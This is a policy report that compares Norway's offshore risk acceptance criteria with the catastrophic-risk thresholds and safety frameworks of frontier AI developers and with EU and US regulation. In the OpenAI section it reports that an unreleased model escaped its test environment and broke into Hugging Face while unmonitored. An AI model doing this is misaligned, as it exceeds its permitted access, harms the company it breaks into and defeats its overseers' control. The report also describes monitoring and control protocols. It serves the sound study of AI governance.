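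*Tilnærming til akseptkriterier i prosjekter og drift* ("Approach to acceptance criteria in projects and operation"), by Samdal, safety adviser at the operator Equinor, associates the traditional use of criteria with black-and-white thinking and little awareness of uncertainty. The industry developed RISP, its simplified method, in response to the new definition of risk in 2015. Instead of updating the risk analyses of operating platforms at fixed dates, Equinor now checks whether changes to the platform, its operation or the methods of analysis make an update necessary. Samdal considers criteria less important during operation than information for managing barriers, emergencies and deviations.

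Fløttum, also from Safetec, thought companies could keep the criteria and still produce useful risk analyses if they paid less attention to the limit and involved the analysts more closely in design. Fløttum called ALARP a good principle that is hard to apply, and said the growing focus on costs had made it harder.

Braut (2021), a speaker from the health sector, questioned whether stricter supervision would help in *Korleis regulera for å oppnå god risikostyring?* ("How to regulate to achieve good risk management?"). Braut finds that inspections often have a good effect where they take place but doubts that the effect spreads. Firmer control can make companies comply with specific rules, but correcting the worst companies does not necessarily improve the rest. This weakens the case for tightening limits to improve the whole industry. This doubt matters less if the aim is to secure a minimum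 level, since the worst companies are then the ones that need to change.

### The 2023 assessment

The regulator next wanted a practical comparison of all four options. It gave the work to Proactima, the consultancy that had produced the 2020 evaluation. Three of the four authors had also worked on that evaluation. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier* ("Risk acceptance criteria"), compared the options on 14 attributes, which they took from research on regulation and adjusted after comments from the regulator. The attributes fall into four groups:

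- **Overall aims:** world-leading safety, agreement with the intentions of the regulations, continuous improvement, adequate safety, and balance between different concerns
- **Quality of risk management:** flexibility, transparency and consistency, clear responsibility, and ease of communication
- **Ethics:** fairness and similar principles, and cooperation
- **Practicality:** how well the option works in use, how much the rules must change, and the expertise and staff it requires

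The team scored each option by consensus in internal meetings, using a five-colour scale from "large advantage" to "large disadvantage", and gave written reasons. The option with a few state limits usually scored between principles only and today's rule, so the table shows the team's reasoning for the other three.

| Attribute | Principles only | Today's rule with reasons | Tightening limits |
|---|---|---|---|
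| Continuous improvement | Central to the option, but ALARP has been hard to apply | Tends to fix safety at its present level | Encourages improvement, but may hinder as well as stimulate innovation |
| Adequate safety | Allows a specific judgement of each case | Controls some important risks and misses others | The same, with stricter and more rigid limits |
| Transparency | Outsiders may not see the reasons for a decision, and decisions may be inconsistent | Criteria make decisions clearer and more consistent | The same |
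| Responsibility | Clearly lies with managers | Analysts may in effect make the decision | The same |
| Cooperation | Leaves room for employees and others to take part | Gives experts more power | The same |
| Practical use | Depends on skill and good intentions | Results often come after the decision | Platforms may end up with many different requirements |
| Change to the rules | Large, with risks | Little or none | Large, with risks |

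The team also considered four situations to see whether the answers depended on the decision:

1. **An early study of a new concept.** The example is an unmanned platform that workers reach by a gangway from a ship. Knowledge is weak, and a company would hardly calculate risk at this stage. Under today's rule it would consider whether the concept could meet the limits later. With stricter limits, it might discover a problem only after it had in effect chosen the concept.
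2. **Improving a chosen concept.** The example is the design of explosion walls. Knowledge is stronger, which makes numerical criteria somewhat easier to use.
3. **A major change during operation.** When a company extends a platform's life, a calculated FAR rests on weak knowledge and may describe the risk poorly.
4. **A maintenance job.** A FAR limit would be hard to apply, although workers could use a simple red, yellow and green scale. The industry's standard method for planning such jobs does not use acceptance criteria.

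Most of the attributes did not depend on the situation. The main exception was tightening limits, which suited familiar technology better than new technology.

Aven and colleagues found no option clearly better or worse than the others. They did not add up the scores, because that would require deciding how much each attribute matters, which is a value judgement. A union might care most about workers' safety, while a company might prefer the freedom that principles alone would give it. If companies, unions and the regulator trust each other, tightening limits may be unnecessarily restrictive. If they do not, the limits may be more suitable. Aven and colleagues also saw an argument for keeping today's rule, since changing it would take time and money without a clear gain.

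The assessment sets out the arguments well, but it is weak evidence about how the options would perform. The scores are the judgements of one small team, which did not test the options on real projects. The authors acknowledge that another group could reasonably reach different scores. They add that tightening limits, Vinnem's preferred option, would have done better if they had believed in an objective risk that analysts can estimate precisely.

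Ersdal's presentation, from when the work was still under way, shows provisional scores that favoured the principles-only option more clearly than the final text does. That option got the best marks for both minimum safety and further risk reduction, whatever the strength of knowledge. Tightening limits got a good mark only for minimum safety where knowledge was strong, and at best a neutral mark for further risk reduction. The final text questions whether companies would improve safety under principles alone.

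### The legal position in 2026

Havtil published the assessment in 2024 to help inform its further work on acceptance criteria, including how requirements are worded. It did not choose between the options.

The regulations have since gone through two rounds of proposed changes. Havtil's *Endringsforskrifter til høring 2025* (2025), the draft for the first round, included changes to the guidelines to the Management Regulations. Section 9 of those regulations still has its wording from January 2018.

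In the second round, Havtil's *Endringsforskrifter til høring 2026* (2026) proposes amendments to the Management Regulations that begin at Section 17. They cover, among other things, digital security in risk analyses and consent for certain diving operations at onshore plants. In the covering letter, *Høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten og for transport og lagring* (2026), Havtil expects no substantial economic or administrative consequences for the industry or the authorities. Abolishing the duty to set risk acceptance criteria, or requiring approval of those criteria, would be hard to reconcile with that expectation.

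A week later, Havtil's *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket* (2026) added changes to the guidelines on qualifying new technology. Two of these guidelines are also for a "Section 9", but in the Facilities Regulations and the Technical and Operational Regulations. The consultation closed on 1 October 2026. If Havtil adopts the amendments as proposed, operators will still have to set their own acceptance criteria in 2027, and the Section 9 on acceptance criteria will not require them to justify the level they choose, tighten it over time or have it approved.

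Practice has changed more than the law. The 2024 edition of the industry standard NORSOK Z-013 puts less weight on acceptance criteria, and Aven and colleagues link its approach to the option of having the state set a few limits, although the companies' own limits remain in force. Ersdal had expected the reverse, that companies would probably go on using their criteria much as before even if the regulator removed the requirement to set them.

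## AI developers set their own limits for catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, also set their own limits for catastrophic risk. They began voluntarily in 2023. The largest developers are now expected to set such limits under European and Californian rules, and will be under New York and Illinois laws from January 2027. None of these rules contains a number like Norway's 10⁻⁴.

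Most of the companies' limits are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model at which its developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a FAR limit concerns the harm that analysts expect. Suppose two companies release models that are equally good at helping a novice make a biological weapon, but one company's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get such help and the other's block 90%. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but attempts succeed ten times as often at the second company.

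### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

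Each company could choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate. The commitments set no common measure of risk and no penalty for breaking them. In Norwegian terms, the companies promised to write acceptance criteria and follow them, but the promise was not legally binding.

Anthropic had already published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a few days before the summit. All three companies have since qualified the promise to stop.

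### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version matched capability levels with the safeguards they would need. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not put a number on "acceptable".

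Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It gives its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

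The threshold that has mattered most in 2026 concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

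Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies some measure of capability by b each year, a rate f times as fast multiplies it by

bᶠ

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so b is 9. At double the rate, the yearly growth is 9² = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

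Crossing this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans instead to:

- carry out ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- test its models systematically for harmful tendencies
- make its own testers better at getting around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses
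- report on all of this in public, with at least one external reviewer

Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on its competitors' models and safeguards. If Anthropic has a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as strong. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

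These commitments do not cover the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a company to hurry. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that leaves its managers to decide whether to pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must approve it first. The risk report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. This is close to Vatn's view that people accept a decision rather than a risk on its own.

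#### A threshold that was hard to measure

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, whereas Norwegian operators kept the same FAR limit for more than 20. Some changes tightened the procedure. Since April 2026, for example, the trust has been able to demand an external review. Others reduced what Anthropic had to do. After completing one round of tests three days late in 2024, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In 2025, it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against attacks by sophisticated insiders, because it considered such protection unnecessary for the risks in question.

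Anthropic's threshold for AI research changed repeatedly as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later, clarified the new threshold in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, a constant or slowing overall rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, which it concedes has been hard to define.

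On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the disclosure concerned a trend rather than a single model.

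METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97.

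In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means yearly growth of about 76-fold (9¹·⁹⁷), compared with 81-fold at the threshold. A small change in the data or the baseline could reverse the result. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The evaluators could still publish their conclusions about the risk and their disagreement about the threshold.

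Anthropic took further steps on 30 November. It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also planned to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and might lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Version 3.4 of the policy lists neither measure among the plans for this threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's voluntary steps as a model for legislation, but his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable.

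### OpenAI

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, also records that OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee these decisions.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not specify how unlikely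 such harm must be.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can "find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them" in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

The Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

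Fortune (2025) described the rewrite as a loosening because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions. This is partly due to a change in what the rating measures. The old rating described the risk after safeguards, while "High" now describes the model's capability before them, so the same model could be High under the new rules and medium under the old. OpenAI more clearly loosened the framework when it stopped treating large-scale persuasion as one of the main risks and moved it to its terms of service.

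OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Fortune understood the exception to cover models that OpenAI rated as a critical risk.

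The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one but too vague, because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Two teams could agree that a model should be rated High and still disagree about whether it is ready for release.

#### The first model above the highest threshold

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. On 7 August, OpenAI separately concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

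OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also required monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models above a certain capability. Staff on call are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

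The threshold affected OpenAI's decisions here. Once the company thought Astra might be Critical, it applied its strictest security requirements and left many Astra workloads paused until they complied. But the break-in had involved a different model, and the gap in monitoring was discovered only through the incident.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and set out the safeguards for Astra's release. By November it had released a later version, according to its announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Even the framework's highest threshold therefore determines what safeguards a model needs and does not limit its capability.

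OpenAI has promised to revise the framework again. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, though it concedes that AI is harder to analyse. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that OpenAI has also let four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company.

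### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also relies on capability levels. The main ones are "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to actors with low to medium resources resulted in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

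Of the three companies' thresholds, Google's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, because expected harm combines the likelihood of harm with its size. But Google gave no figure for either. An analyst comparing a model with this level would have to decide how many deaths count as severe and how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google applies security measures and safeguards against misuse, and reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Version 3.0 of its framework extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company and added a critical level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

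Google's own governance bodies decide whether the response is adequate. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework gave several internal councils as examples. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this section as thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

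The 2026 revision did tighten some requirements, adding a new type of capability level and raising the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google had already warned in version 2.0 of the framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition is broader than OpenAI's because Google did not specify what it would have to show before relying on it.

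### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A developer that does not sign must show compliance in another way.

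The Code uses almost the same term as Norwegian law. Measure 4.1 concerns "systemic risk acceptance criteria", and each company writes its own. For four risks, the company must define tiers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must exceed the model's current capabilities. For other systemic risks, the company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

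The company must also explain how it will use its criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that the risks are acceptable. Norway's Section 9 requires no such explanation. A company that proposed a lax tier in Europe would have to defend it in a document that goes to the regulator.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in testing, changes in the risk and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose a company sets a tier at a score of 60% on a set of tasks in planning a biological attack. If it thinks a skilled user could score ten percentage points higher with the model than its testers did, it should treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier. Aven's method similarly requires a wider margin when knowledge is weaker.

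If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not continue developing or selling the model until it has reduced the risk. Once it finds the risks acceptable, it must keep monitoring them and maintain appropriate safeguards, but the Code contains no general duty to reduce them as far as practicable and no test like ALARP for each further measure.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the European and Californian requirements, and the document shows the Code's influence. It has a section on determining whether systemic risks are acceptable, followed by tiers for the Code's four risks. One is harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier. The Code required OpenAI to cover this risk but let it decide where to set the tier.

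The European AI Office, part of the Commission, checks compliance and receives each company's framework and a report on each model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the requirements, and it can demand information and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

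The Commission does not approve the criteria in advance, and the Code contains no probability or number of deaths to judge them against. If a company and the Commission disagreed about a tier, they would have to argue about the justification.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must then comply with its own framework, just as Norwegian petroleum operators must comply with the risk acceptance criteria they set. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

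SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, whereas the British regulator's limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more is one in 5,000 per year. SB 53 itself would not stop a developer from accepting a yearly chance of one in 100, provided the developer described its approach truthfully and followed it.

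A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No agency approves the thresholds or the change. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a developer that has met its own thresholds to reduce the risk further.

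A company's legally binding framework may differ from the one it advertises as its main safety policy. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses legal definitions such as California's in separate documents, and OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework. A company that departs from its voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily break SB 53, although the law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

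New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have ruled that a company's own limit was too lax. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. A new state office will oversee the developers.

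Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised, but the company still chooses the thresholds. These checks could matter, given that the Norwegian Auditor General found breaches that had been falsely reported as corrected.

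None of the three state laws gives an agency general power to block a model because its risk is too high. Congress has considered giving the federal government this power. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

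The table compares the rules for AI with Section 9 of Norway's Management Regulations and the duty to reduce risk that accompanies it.

| Rule | Who fixes the limit | Probability or size of harm | Who checks | Further reduction once the limit is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Section 9 | The operator, without having to justify the level | Neither; the operator chooses the measure | Havtil, mainly through audits, and the licence partners | Yes, unless the cost is significantly disproportionate |
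| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify its criteria | Neither; measurable tiers of capability | The AI Office, which can evaluate models | No general duty |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The attorney general, after a suspected violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer | Size, as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | No |
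| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | The developer | Size | Independent auditors from 2028, and the state | No |

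## Which Norwegian lessons apply to AI developers

Writers on AI regulation rarely mention offshore oil and gas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who look for lessons in domestic safety regulation draw on nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. One exception is the GovAI paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which cites Abrahamsen and Aven's argument that the authorities should define risk acceptance criteria. The paper uses it only to argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. No published study appears to test the other Norwegian findings on AI companies, so the conclusions below are inferences from two separate bodies of evidence.

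### Limits that do not bind

The usual Norwegian limit of 10 on the fatal accident rate (FAR) rarely affects a design because the actual risk is about a tenth of that limit. AI developers, by contrast, have reached some of their most important thresholds within three years of publishing them. OpenAI then kept many Astra workloads paused for a time, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

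A threshold limits risk only if the company has also decided how much risk may remain once its safeguards are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated the most risk it would accept by giving both an amount of harm and a probability. xAI gave an amount, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no probability. No company gave a figure for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as the largest share of attacks that may get past them.

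These scores measure written commitments rather than practice, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. However, a company can weaken a threshold by revising it as its models approach it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google, for example, had set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version still referred to acceleration but dropped the factor of two and replaced the dates with "historical rates", although Google's announcement described its capability levels as sharper.

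Developers can reply that they wrote the first thresholds for systems nobody had built, so revisions were inevitable. Zhu's count also leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, slightly less than half of all changes weakened something. The count gives a minor loosening the same weight as a dropped promise to pause. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

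The Norwegian finding therefore applies to AI in a different form. Unlike Norwegian companies, which keep a limit too high to matter, AI developers set thresholds low enough to reach. But they decide for themselves what to do when they reach one, and they can change the threshold.

### Losses that fall on others

A company can lose no more than its own value, however much harm it causes. Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost society, including the company, $10 trillion. In the toy model used earlier for an oil company, the probability of disaster that a company chooses is inversely proportional to the loss it bears. The ratio between the company's choice and the best choice for society is therefore

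$10 trillion ÷ $500 billion = 20

If the best yearly probability for society were one in 100,000, the company would stop reducing the risk at one in 5,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but the problem could be worse than offshore because the ratio here is 20, whereas the same model used a ratio of five for offshore. Even the lower end of what OpenAI defines as severe harm is comparable to the assumed value of the whole company.

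Competition can widen the gap. Suppose each dollar the developer spends on safety also costs it a dollar in sales, because faster rivals take some of its customers. The rivals gain those sales, so society does not lose them, but the company still counts them as a cost. It then stops reducing the risk at twice the earlier probability, which is 40 times the best level for society.

Reputation can narrow the gap, but only for risks that give warning through smaller incidents. It cannot raise the company's maximum loss, because the $500 billion already includes the value of its reputation. But it makes small incidents expensive, and those happen more often. Suppose there are 1,000 small incidents for every catastrophe, each costs the company $0.5 billion in customers who move to rivals, and the same safety work prevents both. The company then has $1 trillion at stake for each catastrophe instead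 of $500 billion, and the ratio falls from 20 to 10.

The model also leaves out the people who run the company. A global catastrophe could kill them and their families, whereas an oil executive on land is safe from a platform fire. This gives them a real reason for caution, but people who fear for their own lives do not necessarily give full weight to the lives of millions of strangers. They may also believe that slowing down would protect nobody because a less careful rival would build the same system anyway.

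This is the Norwegian finding that applies most clearly to AI. Nobody has measured the size of the gap, but its cause is not specific to oil.

### Whether passing the limit replaces improvement

In Norwegian projects, companies often look for further safety measures only after they have settled the design, when changes are expensive. AI developers face a similar timing problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety engineers prefer an inherently safe design to added guards, and guards to instructions for users. For AI, the closest equivalent to an inherently safe design is filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

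A developer has to do this before or during training. If it waits until after training to compare the model with a threshold, it may have to choose between an expensive new training run and safeguards added to the finished model. Such safeguards often fail against determined users. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Filtering training data seems able to prevent a model from learning some complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

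No study has followed AI projects closely enough to show whether developers stop looking for improvements once a model is below a threshold. The European Code of Practice and the three American state laws would allow them to stop. But a developer releases new models far more often than an oil company designs a platform, so it has more occasions to improve its safeguards.

Copying the ALARP test into AI law would create its own problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Even a tiny reduction in its probability would then be worth any amount of money, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate. A regulator could avoid this by comparing safety measures with each other. If one filter halves the number of successful attacks for $1 million and another does so for $50 million,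 the developer has no good reason to omit the first, whatever value anyone puts on the catastrophe.

The lesson about timing therefore applies to AI, which is a reason to assess risk before a large training run. The claim that passing a limit makes companies complacent remains unproven for AI.

### Limits that fall behind the technology

Norwegian platforms became safer while the limits stayed the same, so the limits lost whatever influence they had. AI developers revise their thresholds often, and their models are becoming more dangerous as well as easier to protect. The problem for AI developers lies in the baseline, so repeating the Norwegian complaint about outdated limits would not address it.

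Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to what already exists. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with every release, the total can grow while each step looks small. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the existing risk and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After 20 releases the risk is

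1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times its original level, although no developer has exceeded its limit.

Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure for some harms. Criminals broke into computers long before they had AI, and a developer should not have to answer for every cyberattack. For such harms, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in risk, but they want a clear rule for setting the baseline. If the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

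A baseline fixed on a set date would prevent this drift. It would become harder to use over time, because nobody can observe how many cyberattacks there would have been in 2030 without the AI models released since 2024. But even a rough fixed baseline would show a rise that comparisons with last year's model hide.

### Numbers that need strong knowledge

The American aviation regulator limits the probability of any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can support such a number with long records of how aircraft and their parts fail. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from and do not fully understand why their systems fail. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found no relevant historical data on loss of control.

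Under Ersdal's test for Norwegian risk analyses, different teams should get the same result. Teams analysing loss of control over an AI system probably would not. They are more likely to agree about cyberattacks, because they can divide an attack into steps, start from data on attacks without AI, and estimate how much an AI model helps at each step. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk.

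The main argument for using numbers despite weak knowledge is that a company accepts some probability of harm whenever it releases a model, even if it refuses to state one. Koessler and colleagues give this argument considerable weight. They propose that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to proceed.

Suppose, for example, that the limit allows a model to add at most 10⁻⁵ to the yearly probability of a successful biological attack. Analysts think that 20 groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than

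10⁻⁵ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million. The developer looks for the level of ability at which a model would give that much help, and sets its capability threshold there. But if 200 groups would try, the permitted increase is only one in 20 million. An error in counting groups therefore moves the threshold as much as an equal error in the limit itself. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the threshold and not determine it.

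They also warn that a strict numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no assessor can easily steer the total below the limit.

Better data would not settle what the limit should be. Across industries and countries, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a factor of 100,000.

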